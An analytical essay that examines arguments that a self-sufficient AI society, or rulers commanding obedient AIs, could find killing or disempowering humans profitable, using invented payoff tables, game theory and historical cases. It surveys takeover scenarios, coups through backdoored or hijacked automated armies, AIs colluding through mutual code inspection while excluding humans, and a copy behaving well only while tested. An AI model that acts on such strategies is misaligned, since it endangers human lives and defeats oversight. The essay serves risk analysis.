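# Whether a Separate Society of AIs Would Make Mass Killing or Disempowerment of Humans Pay

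## The argument and its parts

A separate AI society is a hypothetical population of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that could sustain and defend itself without human work and would settle its disputes by rules that need not include humans. Writers on catastrophic risk discuss it because some of them think such a society, or the humans in command of it, would have much to gain and little to lose from dispossessing or killing people.

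This is not the best-known reason for worrying about AI, which starts from faulty goals. In *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, for example, the philosopher Leonard Dung reasons that developers will probably fail to give some powerful system the goals they intended, and that disempowering humanity would serve a large range of unintended ones. The argument about a separate society starts instead from what people are worth to whoever could harm them:

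1. Powerful groups have spared large populations partly because attacking them would have cost more than it gained.
2. Much of that cost came from needing people, as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, trading partners and collaborators.
3. A separate AI society would not need people for any of these purposes.
4. For such a society, or for humans who command it, attacking a population could therefore become a viable strategy, meaning one whose expected gains exceed its expected costs.

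Premises 1 and 2 are claims about history. The word "partly" matters in them because law, religion, sympathy and habit have also protected people, and the argument applies only to the share of protection that came from need. Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, but whether anyone will ever build such a society is an open question. The step to 4 is weaker than it looks, because removing one deterrent to an attack does not show that the gains would outweigh those that remain.

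The forum post *Doom argument without ASI or misalignment* makes a much stronger version of the argument. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.) Its anonymous author reasons from seven premises, among them that national power rests on military strength and trade, that both require labour, and that most of today's capital goes into feeding, housing, entertaining and treating people. Once AI does the work, a government could redirect that capital to weapons and exports. Governments that didn't would lose to those that did, so most of humanity would die even though no one wanted it. The post treats this outcome as inevitable rather than merely possible, almost entirely because it claims that redirecting the capital would multiply a nation's power many times over. It infers this from the premise that a majority of capital serves people, but redirecting a bare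 majority would only roughly double a nation's power, and only if the government could turn hospitals and bakeries into arms factories at no cost.

### Three conditions of separateness

Economic self-sufficiency is the ability to make and repair everything a society runs on, including energy, chips and machines, without outside labour. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, tests for it by asking whether AIs could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would need robots to keep power stations running, mine quartz, make it into wafers, etch the wafers into chips and construct the buildings that house them. Having the skills to do this work would not be enough. Cotra notes that humans might go on building and repairing power plants long after AIs could do the work, and AIs in that position might struggle to replace them in time.

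Self-sufficiency also comes in degrees. In a 2026 conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, published as *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guessed that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. She would like someone to track that number as it falls, because once it reaches the thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to sustain the AIs.

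A society has its own means of force if it can attack and defend itself without human soldiers. It has its own rules if its members can settle disputes among themselves without human courts and without giving humans any standing.

These conditions need not arrive together. In a separate post on the stages of automation, Cotra places fully automated militaries well after bare self-sufficiency, so there could be a period when machines could run the economy but human armies still held the weapons. The order could also reverse. Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. Lee can imagine an AI making all the high-level decisions for a society whose human workers wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, though he hopes people would not put up with it. One scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal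 Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes both stages. Two AI systems win a war and rule the survivors, who live pleasantly enough. The systems then quietly build a robot economy that no longer needs humans, and they kill the humans only after that. The scenario is a story and proves nothing about likelihood, but it shows why AIs' dependence on humans, once the AIs have the force to rule, protects people's lives but little else.

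Whether AIs live under separate laws may matter as much as whether they have a separate economy. AIs could be economically self-sufficient and still not be fully separate if they own property, sign contracts and sue under the same law as everyone else. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi expects expropriation to be more likely when a "sharply delineated" society of AIs suddenly meets the human one.

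### Three outcomes and two kinds of actor

Disempowerment is most humans' lasting loss of any real influence over what happens to them, with or without violence. Expropriation is taking a group's property without its consent or fair payment. Mass killing is the deliberate killing of large numbers of defenceless people outside combat. It is a wider category than genocide, which legally requires intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group.

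Killing people and disempowering them bring an attacker different benefits, so an analysis of incentives should not treat killing as simply the extreme case of disempowerment, as several writers do. An attacker who wants land can get it by expropriation. Killing the former owners only saves the cost of their upkeep and removes whatever danger they still posed, so anyone who argues that mass killing would follow has to show that these extra benefits are worth having. Disempowerment may also happen without an attacker. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes AI systems outcompeting humans for land, energy and raw materials until people in a nominally rich economy struggle to afford necessities. Large numbers of people could die that way without anyone deciding to kill them.

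The attacker could be a group of AIs acting for themselves or a group of humans commanding AIs. Bales distinguishes these cases in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, and adds that showing AIs could seize vast power does not by itself show that humans would end up disempowered. The forum post's actors are governments, and its scenario requires AIs that obey them, so its argument would hold even if developers could always give AI the goals they intend. An argument about AIs acting for themselves must also show that they have some goal that people's resources would serve.

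### The payoff comparison

The gains and costs that appear in these arguments fit into one sum. It is a bookkeeping device assembled from several writers' reasoning, not a published model, and nobody has measured its terms. An attack is viable when

resources seized + upkeep saved + threat removed > production and trade lost + fighting + recruitment + damage to trust

with every term an expected value, measured against leaving the population alone.

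| Term | What it counts | Where the positions part |
|---|---|---|
| Resources seized | Land, minerals, energy, machines | Those who think need protected people expect this to outgrow the value of human work |
| Upkeep saved | What people would otherwise consume | Large in the forum post; small if the AI economy dwarfs human consumption |
| Threat removed | The chance that people later attack, or switch the AIs off | Shared law or trade might lower it without violence |
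| Production and trade lost | What the population would have made, paid or sold | Defenders of trade say it stays large; the argument from need puts it near zero |
| Fighting | Losses and destruction in the attack | Depends on how well people can defend themselves or retaliate |
| Recruitment | Finding and keeping people willing to carry the attack out | Near zero if obedient machines replace them |
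| Damage to trust | Each attacker's fear of being next | Large if one property law covers everybody; small if AIs keep rules that leave humans out |

An invented example shows how the gain from an attack can rise while the attacker's wishes stay the same. Suppose a region produces 100 a year, 20 from its minerals and 80 from its inhabitants' work, and a stronger neighbour collects 30 of this through taxes and trade. If the neighbour drove everyone out, it would get only the 20 from minerals, 10 a year less than before, and would also have to pay soldiers. Now suppose machines can do the inhabitants' work for 25 a year. Driving everyone out would then yield 75, and the neighbour would have to decide whether an extra 45 a year is worth the fighting, the recruiting and the mistrust. This second calculation assumes that land is scarce. If the neighbour could run the same machines on empty land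 at home, it would get most of the gain without driving anyone out.

Economists have modelled parts of this calculation. Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *Strategic Mass Killings*, predict that mass killing is most likely where, among other things, labour is unproductive and resource rents (income from land, minerals or energy beyond the cost of extraction) are large. For AI, Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even a superintelligence that cared nothing for people would, if patient, take only part of what they make, because people who lose everything stop producing. Thompson concedes that a self-sufficient AI would not rely on human inputs, and infers that it would have little reason to steal. That inference holds only if labour is all that people have to offer, and a society of AIs that didn't need human workers could still want the land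 they live on.

The production term is very large at present. The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself too, because nobody would be left to keep it running.

A commenter under the forum post objects that nuclear powers could retaliate however many drones an attacker had built. Nuclear retaliation is a serious deterrent between states, but it does much less to protect a population attacked by its own government, which is the case the post describes.

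The essay *Populectomy.ai* is based entirely on recruitment, which also worries the AI developer Anthropic. In its January 2026 document on how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic observes that people seizing power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to go along, and that advanced AI could make those people unnecessary. It wants Claude to count itself among the "many hands" such seizures require, and to refuse. If that worked, replacing soldiers with machines would not remove the difficulty of recruiting, which would depend on whether the machines could refuse.

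### Commitment problems and focal points

Two of the terms, the threat removed and the damage to trust, depend on what the parties expect of one another. Two ideas from game theory help explain these expectations.

A commitment problem arises when two parties would both gain from a deal but neither can trust the other to keep it later. For example, a man may want to sell a bicycle by post to a stranger who is willing to pay his price. Whoever goes first, by sending the bicycle or the money, risks getting nothing in return. Without a court or a mutual friend to enforce the deal, the sale may not happen even though both want it. The lecture slides *Commitment Problems* (2019) treat strikes, lawsuits and wars as cases of the same puzzle, which is why conflicts happen even though they are wasteful and some settlement would leave both sides better off.

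The standard treatment of this puzzle is the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 20. Fighting is then worth 30 to each state, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 30. Fearon therefore argues that an explanation of war must show why the parties could not reach a better bargain, not just that the war's expected benefits exceeded its costs. One of his answers is that states cannot always commit themselves to keeping a bargain. He uses this to explain preventive war, in which a declining power attacks a rising one because no promise the rising power makes today will bind it once it is strong.

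Humans and increasingly capable AIs could end up in that position. The AIs might promise to respect people's property for good, and people might promise never to switch the AIs off, but it is hard to see who would enforce either promise. Each side would then have a reason to move early, and the "threat removed" term would grow even if neither side wanted anything the other owned. This problem counts both for and against the argument about need, because AIs planning an attack together would also have to trust one another's promises about the spoils.

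A focal point is a rule or boundary on which many parties converge because each expects the others to. The economist Thomas Schelling, who introduced the idea in 1960, asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York City if they could not communicate beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The booth is a better meeting place than many others only because each person expects the other to think of it.

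Similarly, AIs might leave one another's property alone because each expects the rest to do so. Whether this convention protects humans depends on whether it covers everyone's property or only that of AIs. If it covers only AIs' property, AIs that attacked humans might lose very little of the other AIs' trust.

### Viable and chosen

A strategy is viable if an actor would gain more than it lost by pursuing it, whether or not any actor would want to. Affection for people or moral scruples could be counted among the losses, but leaving them out makes it possible to ask separately what an actor stands to gain and what it cares about. Assadi attributes many historical wars of extermination, such as the Holocaust, to irrational ideology, and attackers moved by ideology may go ahead even when they stand to lose more than they gain. An actor that values people may also refuse an attack that would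 benefit it greatly.

Anthropic tries to build in a refusal of this second sort. The "hard constraints" in its document include a rule that Claude must never take part in, or help with, any effort to kill most of humanity or disempower it. Claude is not supposed to weigh this rule against other considerations, and a persuasive argument for breaking it should make Claude more suspicious that something has gone wrong. Training may not reliably produce this disposition, and Anthropic describes the constraints as a backstop in case its other efforts fail.

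Refusal by some actors may also not be enough. In the forum post's version, a single government that attacks first can overrun those that hold back, so the majority's refusal to attack protects people only if the majority can also stop the attacker. Anthropic's constraints restrict Claude's own actions and give it no general duty to prevent attacks by others, so they do not provide that protection.

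## The case that populations were spared because they were needed

A powerful group can need people in two ways. It may live partly off their work, which it would lose by killing them or driving them out. AI that could do their jobs would remove that need. The group may also depend on accomplices to attack anyone else, unless AI could do a soldier's job.

### Wealth that an invader cannot carry off

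The forum post *AGI & War* replies to the economist Garett Jones, who suggested in tweets that superintelligence need not be fatal, because very powerful groups already live alongside very weak ones without destroying them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any work people do.) The post treats this argument as reasonable but argues that it overlooks why the powerful hold back.

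Most of the value of production now goes to people for their work, and a smaller part to the owners of land, minerals and machines. An invader who killed the inhabitants would destroy most of what made the country worth invading. Capturing them alive wouldn't help much, because people are hard to control and trade gives access to the same value without a war. For example, the United States could perhaps defeat Mexico easily, but the land and buildings are not worth the trouble. An occupation would ruin much of what Mexicans produce, and the US would lose an important trading partner.

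AGI would change this by pushing wages down to roughly the cost of running an AI that does the same job, because no employer would pay a person more than that. Natural resources would become expensive by comparison. People would then live on income from what they own, and "unlike humans, property is easy to steal". If the US defeated Mexico, it could take the country's land and minerals, kill its human and AI populations, and replace them with copies of its own AIs. The copies would produce and buy about as much as the old inhabitants, so the US would not lose much trade.

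That last step matters a good deal. Losing a trading partner is normally a reason not to conquer it, however rich its land is, but the loss matters little if the conqueror can manufacture a new partner. The claim that property is easy to steal is weaker. It holds for land and minerals, but a bank balance or a share in a company is worth something only while a court honours it, and a chip factory is easy to wreck in a war. Much of a rich AI economy might therefore be nearly as hard for an invader to carry off as its people had been.

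The author expects trade balances to shift and political instability to follow well before full automation. *AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order* (2026) describes the same process within countries and between them. Workers lose leverage over their government once the economy can do without them. If one country gets far ahead of the others in productivity, it gains less from trading with them and has less reason to uphold the rules that make trade possible.

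### A worked example

Suppose a country produces 100 a year, 70 from its people's work and 30 from land and machines. A stronger neighbour gains 20 a year from trade in what the people make. Then AI takes over almost all the work. The country still produces 100, but only 2 comes from people's work and 98 from land and machines, and the neighbour's gain from trade in what people make falls to 1. The table shows the payoff comparison for an attack in which the neighbour kills or expels the inhabitants and keeps the country. All the numbers are invented, and one-off costs such as the war are spread out into annual amounts.

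| Term | People produce 70 | People produce 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Resources seized | 30 | 98 |
| Upkeep saved | 0 | 0 |
| Threat removed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total gain** | **33** | **101** |
| Production and trade lost | 20 | 1 |
| Fighting | 25 | 25 |
| Recruitment | 5 | 5 |
| Damage to trust | 10 | 10 |
| **Total cost** | **60** | **41** |
| **Gain minus cost** | **−27** | **+60** |

Upkeep saved is zero because the neighbour doesn't feed these people now.

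The attack goes from losing 27 a year to gaining 60, a change of 87. Of that, 19 comes from people's work losing its value to the neighbour and 68 from their property becoming worth more, so "spared because they were needed" describes the smaller part of the change. If the people had stopped being useful while their land and machines still yielded 30, the attack would have brought in 33 and cost 41, and it still wouldn't have paid. In this example, a population becomes a target only if it is rich as well as useless.

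If the neighbour replaces its soldiers with robots, recruitment costs nothing and the surplus rises to 65, but several of the remaining costs could still prevent the attack. If the neighbour's own economy is worth 500 a year and the attack carries a one-in-five chance of retaliation that would destroy 400 of it, the expected loss is 80 and the attack no longer pays. Damage to trust could also prevent the attack if other countries cut the neighbour off, but its cost would have to rise from 10 to more than 75. If machines produce 70 of the 98 and the war wrecks them, the neighbour gains 31 at a cost of 36, at least until it has rebuilt them.

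None of these protections depends on anyone needing the inhabitants. But the inhabitants, or allies who care what happens to them, can retaliate or inflict heavy losses in a war only if they still control some weapons and machines. The inhabitants might control neither if their own government or AIs turned on them.

In the same example, killing adds little to the gain from expropriation. Suppose that once the neighbour holds the land and machines, feeding the survivors costs 5 a year and they still produce 2. Killing them would save 3, and removing the threat would add another 3, out of a total gain of about 100. A commenter under the forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses at a far smaller gain for an AI that had already taken over: killing people would increase its resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Keeping the Earth livable might delay such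 an AI by about a month. The commenter still gives roughly even odds that a takeover would involve billions of deaths, partly because building as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. With so little to gain, an AI that cared even slightly about people would spare them, but one that did not care at all might not accept even a month's delay.

### A race between governments

A neighbour doesn't pay for the upkeep of the people next door, but a country does devote much of its economy to keeping its own people fed, housed and healthy. *Doom argument without ASI or misalignment* is about governments that move this share into weapons and exports once AI does the work, because rivals that did so first would overrun them. The post gets from there to mass killing in three steps:

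1. A government that killed its own population has always made itself weaker, because power required labour. Once AI does most of the work, killing people stops costing power.
2. Killing them and redirecting what they consumed is then the rational move for a government that wants as much power as possible.
3. One government is enough to start the race. The others could stop it only by attacking a nuclear power on the strength of a forecast, which the author thinks unlikely.

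The first step assumes that labour is the only thing a government loses by killing its people. This sets the losses from fighting, recruitment and damage to trust at zero in the payoff comparison, without justification.

The second step has a different problem, because the advantage of killing shrinks as the AI economy grows. Suppose people consume 60 of the 100 units a country produces. A rival that stopped feeding its own people and invested the 60 could eventually have an economy two and a half times as large. But suppose AI has first raised both countries' output to 1,000, while people still consume 60. If each country reinvests whatever its people don't consume at the same rate of return, the rival's lead never exceeds about 6%. It keeps widening only if the more humane country lets its people's consumption rise in step with output. In this kind of competition, a government loses far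 more ground by sharing growth than by keeping its people alive, so the danger of a race to kill would be greatest early on, before the machine economy had outgrown human consumption.

The post's main critic in the comments takes a similar position. This commenter thinks inertia alone makes states unlikely to actively kill their own populations to reclaim resources, but expects states to find that whatever they spend on human welfare is unavailable for autonomous weapons and supercomputers. The argument from inertia is weak if one fast mover in a race could conquer everybody else, but stronger if the fast mover would gain 6%.

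The same commenter expects nuclear weapons to deter attackers with more drones, but worries that every country that wanted to stay out of the trap would have to acquire them, as the war in Ukraine already suggests. The author replies that the first countries to automate will all be nuclear powers anyway.

This reply hurts the author's own argument. If all the governments in the race have nuclear weapons, none can easily overrun another, so the threat that was supposed to make each follow the first mover mostly disappears. Nuclear weapons therefore weaken the post's reason for a government to kill its own people, though they can't stop it from doing so. An AI-built defence against nuclear attack would restore that reason, so the reply could still be right about a world in which deterrence had failed.

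In the comments, the author also describes a milder version, in which governments would redirect land, food and water to exports and other uses. People would "basically be displaced and starve", and governments would actively kill them only if they resisted enough to be a nuisance. This would be expropriation that results in mass death. It's easier to believe than the original version because a government needs far fewer willing people to cut off supplies than to kill a nation.

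### The need for accomplices

*Populectomy.ai* argues that large societies have held together because killing many people "requires many other willing human collaborators", who don't want to be killed themselves. That makes cooperating with rivals a better choice than eliminating them. The paper predicts that mass civilisation will end once a group can eliminate its rivals without human allies. It accepts the thesis of *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people largely because people are useful to them, but holds that the need for accomplices matters more.

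The mechanism is a commitment problem. A leader who wants help with a killing can promise the helpers safety, but has a strong reason to keep that promise only while they are useful, so anyone who joins in has to wonder who will be next. The broader the group under attack, the fewer people can feel sure of staying outside it, so a leader would struggle to recruit for an attack on most of the population. Recruiting for an attack on a clearly marked minority is easier, because the majority can supply the accomplices and feel safe. If the mechanism works as the author describes, it has protected majorities much more than minorities.

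Robots that obeyed orders would not need the promise, because they would have no families in the group under attack and no fear of being next. A leader could therefore give them the same order whether it covered a twentieth of the population or nearly all of it.

A commenter summarised the essay as claiming that AI would have an incentive to keep human numbers low. Its author rejected the summary because the incentives in the essay belong to humans, and the AI is a weapon that does what its owners want. Rivalry and fear of being attacked first are old human motives, and AI only lets its owners act on them without other people's help. Solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend, would therefore not remove the danger. It could even make the danger worse, since the owners would have nothing to fear from a perfectly obedient AI. The author concludes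 that people should resist AI development altogether, through culture and social norms more than through democratic politics.

The argument still needs a motive for killing. The author offers one, claiming that human life would be better with a very small population and carefully selected technology, but also suggests reaching that state without violence. The argument matters even if only a few rulers share this opinion, but someone has to prefer killing rivals to subduing them, when disarming them would often be enough.

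The need for workers and the need for soldiers can each also protect people after the other has ended. A government with robot soldiers that still lived off its people's work could coerce them more harshly than any government today, but it would lose that work by killing them. If machines did the work but the soldiers were still human, a government could stop paying for people's welfare but might not find enough soldiers willing to kill them. A government could kill most of its population with little loss to itself only when both needs had ended. The combined argument therefore requires more than either strand suggests alone, although rule by force requires only the robot soldiers.

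### How soldiers and officials have refused

Perkoski and Chenoweth (2018), in *Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings*, studied uprisings with "maximalist" aims, such as overthrowing a government. In just under half of them, the government committed a mass killing, defined as intentionally killing at least 1,000 civilian noncombatants. The uprisings least likely to suffer mass killings tended to be nonviolent ones that received no material aid from abroad and persuaded members of the military to defect.

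This fits the idea that refusal protects people, but the causation could also be reversed. Soldiers may be readier to desert a government that is already losing, or one that was never going to order a massacre. Governments also found all the accomplices they wanted in just under half of the cases. Because the study counts a killing of 1,000 people, it provides little evidence about whether a government could recruit enough people to kill most of its population, which is the case that matters for the argument in *Populectomy.ai*.

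South Korea's crisis of December 2024 shows more closely how refusal works. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22:27 and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the power to make him lift it. *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, the 2025 verdict that removed him from office, found that he had told commanders to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. The constitutional law blog I-CONnect reports that two colonels resisted. Cho Sung-hyun, who had been ordered to bring the lawmakers out, told his troops not to cross a bridge leading to the Assembly's island. Kim Moon-sang, who controlled the airspace over Seoul, refused three times to let the helicopters through because their commanders wouldn't clearly explain their purpose. The helicopters landed at 23:40, more than an hour after the declaration. Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) recounts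 that at about 1 a.m. 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, which was over by dawn.

Many people obeyed. Soldiers broke windows to get into the building, and the national police chief ordered a complete blockade, so some lawmakers had to climb over a wall. But the court attributed the speed of the vote to resistance by citizens and to the "passive performance of duties by the military and police", who needed only to slow the operation down.

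None of them is reported to have refused for the reason in *Populectomy.ai*, which is fear of becoming the next victim. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the army's special forces, said he had received the order to remove the lawmakers and had not passed it on. He called the order "clearly illegal" and expected those who carried it out to answer for it later, according to OPB's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024). Amnesty International traces such judgements to four decades in which South Koreans had held people to account for past abuses.

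Officers who refuse for legal or moral reasons may protect a minority as well as a majority, so human forces could be a broader safeguard than the essay assumes. But Kwak's calculation depended partly on Yoon losing, since Yoon would have been very unlikely to prosecute the people who obeyed him if he had won. The law served as a focal point, because each officer could expect others to see the order as illegal and hold back, which made it safer to hold back too. Robots with no fear of prosecution and no independent view of the law would not take part in this coordination.

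The Korean case also involved an attempt to seize power, with no order for a massacre. It is evidence that a few refusals may defeat a plan that depends on speed, but not that they would defeat a determined killing campaign lasting months.

### Seizing power with fewer people

Researchers have applied the same reasoning to coups. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that even dictators currently have to rely on other people, and describes how a dictator could end that reliance by building a police force and army of drones and robots designed for total loyalty. Automation could also make coups more likely, because a plotter might take over the machines through a cyberattack, a backdoor or instructions secretly added by an insider. A successful cyberattack would give the attacker control of an automated army, rather than just weakening it as an ordinary attack would.

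The plotters need not be soldiers or politicians. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), on how AI companies use their most advanced systems internally, warns that a small group with such systems could attempt what once took many conspirators. It also describes how power could shift without a plot if governments came to depend on a company's AI for critical operations. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes a related failure, in which officials still sign the orders but the computing infrastructure determines their options.

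Automation may reduce the number of accomplices an attack needs, but until AIs can sustain themselves, people will still have to make the chips and repair the robots. These people have some power to refuse, but they work far from any attack and may not know what the machines are for. A technician who services a drone in March can't refuse to take part in an attack ordered in June. The people at the top would know, and the argument in *Populectomy.ai* applies especially strongly to them. Each member of a small group that had just got rid of everyone else would have good reason to fear the others, and that fear might break up the plot before it began.

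Designers could also try to build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders. In *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, the research organisation Forethought cites the South Korean commanders and worries that, as AI replaces officials and soldiers, nobody will be left to refuse or delay an unlawful order. It proposes limiting how much autonomous force one person can command and requiring several people to authorise the use of such force. It would also like governments to train their AI systems to follow the law as well as instructions. Only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons in the US, and the department could withdraw it at any time.

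Anthropic wants its Claude models to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even when the request comes from Anthropic. But a government can pressure a company in ways it can't pressure thousands of scattered officers. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) reports that on 4 March 2026 the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance. A government that dislikes one model's refusals can also buy another.

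Cho, Kim and Kwak made separate decisions, each of which hurt Yoon's plan. But if one model ran an entire army, its copies would probably all refuse or all obey, and anyone who found a way around the refusal once could use it everywhere. Governments afraid of coups have long divided armed power among rival forces so that no single one can take over, a practice called "counterbalancing". *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* considers a version for computing systems and concludes that it would help only if no single coalition could disable every means of recovering control. Two robot forces that ran on the same model, or in the same data centres, would probably not meet that condition.

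States might have their own reasons to keep people in the chain of command. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war in the past and asks whether military AI could allow the kind of disobedience that helped. It suggests that each country might want its adversaries to keep humans in charge of their weapons, because a fully autonomous force without human compassion would be more dangerous than a hostile general. An agreement to do this would preserve some of the old check on killing, but it would have to hold even though, as the paper says, commanders will regard the faster and possibly cheaper machines as the responsible choice.

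A society of AIs acting on its own behalf would need other AIs as accomplices. Those AIs would have little reason to fear being killed or disempowered next if their rules clearly distinguished them from humans.

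## The case that AIs would keep rules among themselves and leave humans out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, argue that AIs could deal honestly with one another and still take everything people own. They make this argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in response to people who think human property would be safe because AIs will need property law themselves.

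Yudkowsky and Soares aren't sure there would be a society of AIs. One AI might get far enough ahead of its rivals to control the world alone, or several might build a single successor to pursue their combined goals. But if many AIs did live under some kind of law, two of them could agree not to take each other's belongings except through negotiated trade. They could do this without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans, who would be too weak to resist much and too slow to be worth including in a treaty.

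Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that stole from people would mostly not risk its reputation with other AIs. They reason that nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen in his barn concludes that he is a thief. If they are right, the damage to trust would be close to zero in the payoff comparison.

They also expect all AIs to strongly prefer an arrangement that leaves humans out, since the alternative is to pretend that "slow-moving, stupid primates" control almost everything on Earth. How much AIs would gain from this depends on how much people still own by then. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi predicts that AIs will end up controlling most property anyway, by earning higher wages and investing them. If so, AIs would gain much less by taking the rest.

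### Hens, pigs and a city run by mice

The hen comparison shows that people can apply a rule strictly among themselves and not at all to outsiders, but it doesn't show that AIs would treat humans as outsiders. People have never recognised hens as owners, so a farmer breaks no agreement by taking their eggs. Humans, however, would start out owning nearly everything, and AIs might have rented, bought and borrowed from them for years. An AI that rented a warehouse from a person and then seized it would be breaking the kind of agreement it also makes with other AIs, and those AIs might well take note. Yudkowsky and Soares give a better example in the same passage when they point out that, until recently, people often didn't respect the property of people from other cultures, even though those people could own things and make agreements.

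Filan raised pigs as a harder animal case, since they seem to understand not wanting to be killed and people kill them anyway. Assadi replied that animals don't observe a rule against killing either, so there is no mutual arrangement for people to break. Assadi also pointed out that people want pigs for their bodies, whereas nearly all the matter that humans control lies outside their bodies. This second reply removes one motive for killing people, but AIs could still want to take their property.

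Filan also suggested that very advanced AIs might find people as hard to deal with as people find ants, because the agreements worth making would rest on concepts humans can't grasp. Assadi replied that a man selling ice cream on a beach doesn't understand Amazon's contracts or software, yet Amazon doesn't take his stall. A weaker party can be included in trade at whatever level it understands. But Amazon and the ice cream seller are both subject to a state stronger than either. A separate AI society would have no such state above it, so the example supports Assadi only if the AIs chose to enforce humans' rights.

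Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about enforcement. They imagine a city whose founding laws let ordinary mice make all the big decisions by running over a board marked with options. The mice also own most of the property, and the human residents must obey them. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that humans would end up with almost all the real power, even though nobody could say when the revolution would come or what form the next government would take. They argue that we can predict that an unstable arrangement will end without predicting how, and they think human ownership of a world run by AIs would be unstable in the same way.

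The prediction about the mice is surely right, but owners who can't defend their property don't always lose it. A baby who inherits a company keeps it because courts and trustees hold it for the child. Adults uphold that system partly because they have children and were once children themselves. The mice have no such protection, because nobody in the city gains anything by enforcing their rights. The comparison therefore depends on what AIs would gain from enforcing human rights, which it doesn't address. It is also an argument only about disempowerment and expropriation, since the mice lose the city but the story gives the humans no reason to kill them.

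### How AIs might come to trust one another

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could trust one another by means that people couldn't use. AIs might inspect each other's minds to check for honesty, and might redesign themselves to be easier to read if necessary. Two AIs could also oversee the construction of a third that both trusted to represent their joint interests. In their view, humans couldn't join in because they couldn't propose a trustworthy design of their own or tell an honest proposal from a swindle.

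Yudkowsky has held a version of this view for years. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes his ideal case, in which AIs read each other's code, negotiate how much control of the future each will get, and then all adopt one set of goals that reflects the deal.

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), published by Yudkowsky's institute, is an earlier and more detailed source. It is about emulations, which are software copies of human brains, but a talk from January 2010, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extends the reasoning to AI programs in general.

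The scheme begins with a saved copy of one emulation. Its owners put copies of it through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and observe the software directly, until they clearly understand its loyalties. They can then run any number of copies that start with the same motives. Experience might change those motives, so each copy agrees to be deleted after a short time and replaced with a fresh one. Shulman thought that billions of such copies could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force without their values drifting.

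Two governments that distrusted each other could use the same method to enforce a treaty. Each would contribute copies of its own emulation to joint inspection teams, and every inspector would have an independent way to raise the alarm. Messages would be public and too short to hide codes. The teams would regularly return to their saved states, so neither government would need to fear that inspectors would take its secrets back to the other for use in an attack.

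Shulman did not think this had to exclude people. Emulations start as copies of humans, and he hoped that carefully selecting the first ones would preserve more human influence. The same inspectors could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian state.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values have bigger drawbacks than Shulman assumed. Teams and firms achieve a good deal of loyalty, but nations achieve much less. Copies that do different jobs need to adapt to them, and replacing the copies with one standard version would lose those adaptations. Hanson thought that property, contracts and trade would provide most of the same gains with smaller drawbacks. If he is right, AIs would need something like ordinary law, but that doesn't settle whether the law would cover humans.

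### Whether these methods would work

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi objects that neural networks are "opaque even to themselves", so AIs that exchanged their code might learn little about each other's intentions. If parties built an enforcer together, which Assadi calls a treaty bot, one of them could hide a back door in it that a less sophisticated party might be unable to find. This would be a problem between AIs of unequal skill as well as between AIs and humans.

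AIs are still easier to read than humans, although Assadi adds that human brains can be scanned too. Filan points out that an AI's developers can record all its training data and look at every one of its artificial neurons, and Assadi agrees that researchers can already read AI systems better than neuroscientists can read brains.

AIs might also be able to test a partner without understanding its mind. Assadi would find it very useful to simulate a prospective business partner in a thousand scenarios to see whether he would commit fraud. An AI could let a partner do this by handing over a copy of itself. But a copy that recognised the test could behave well until it was over, and the partner could also study all the AI's secrets and weak points.

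Game theorists have studied an idealised version of mind reading. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which both players get 2 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 0.

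Now suppose each player submits a program that reads the other's program before choosing. One simple program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one player switches, the other's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets 0 at best, so neither has a reason to switch. More flexible programs cooperate if they can prove that the other program will too.

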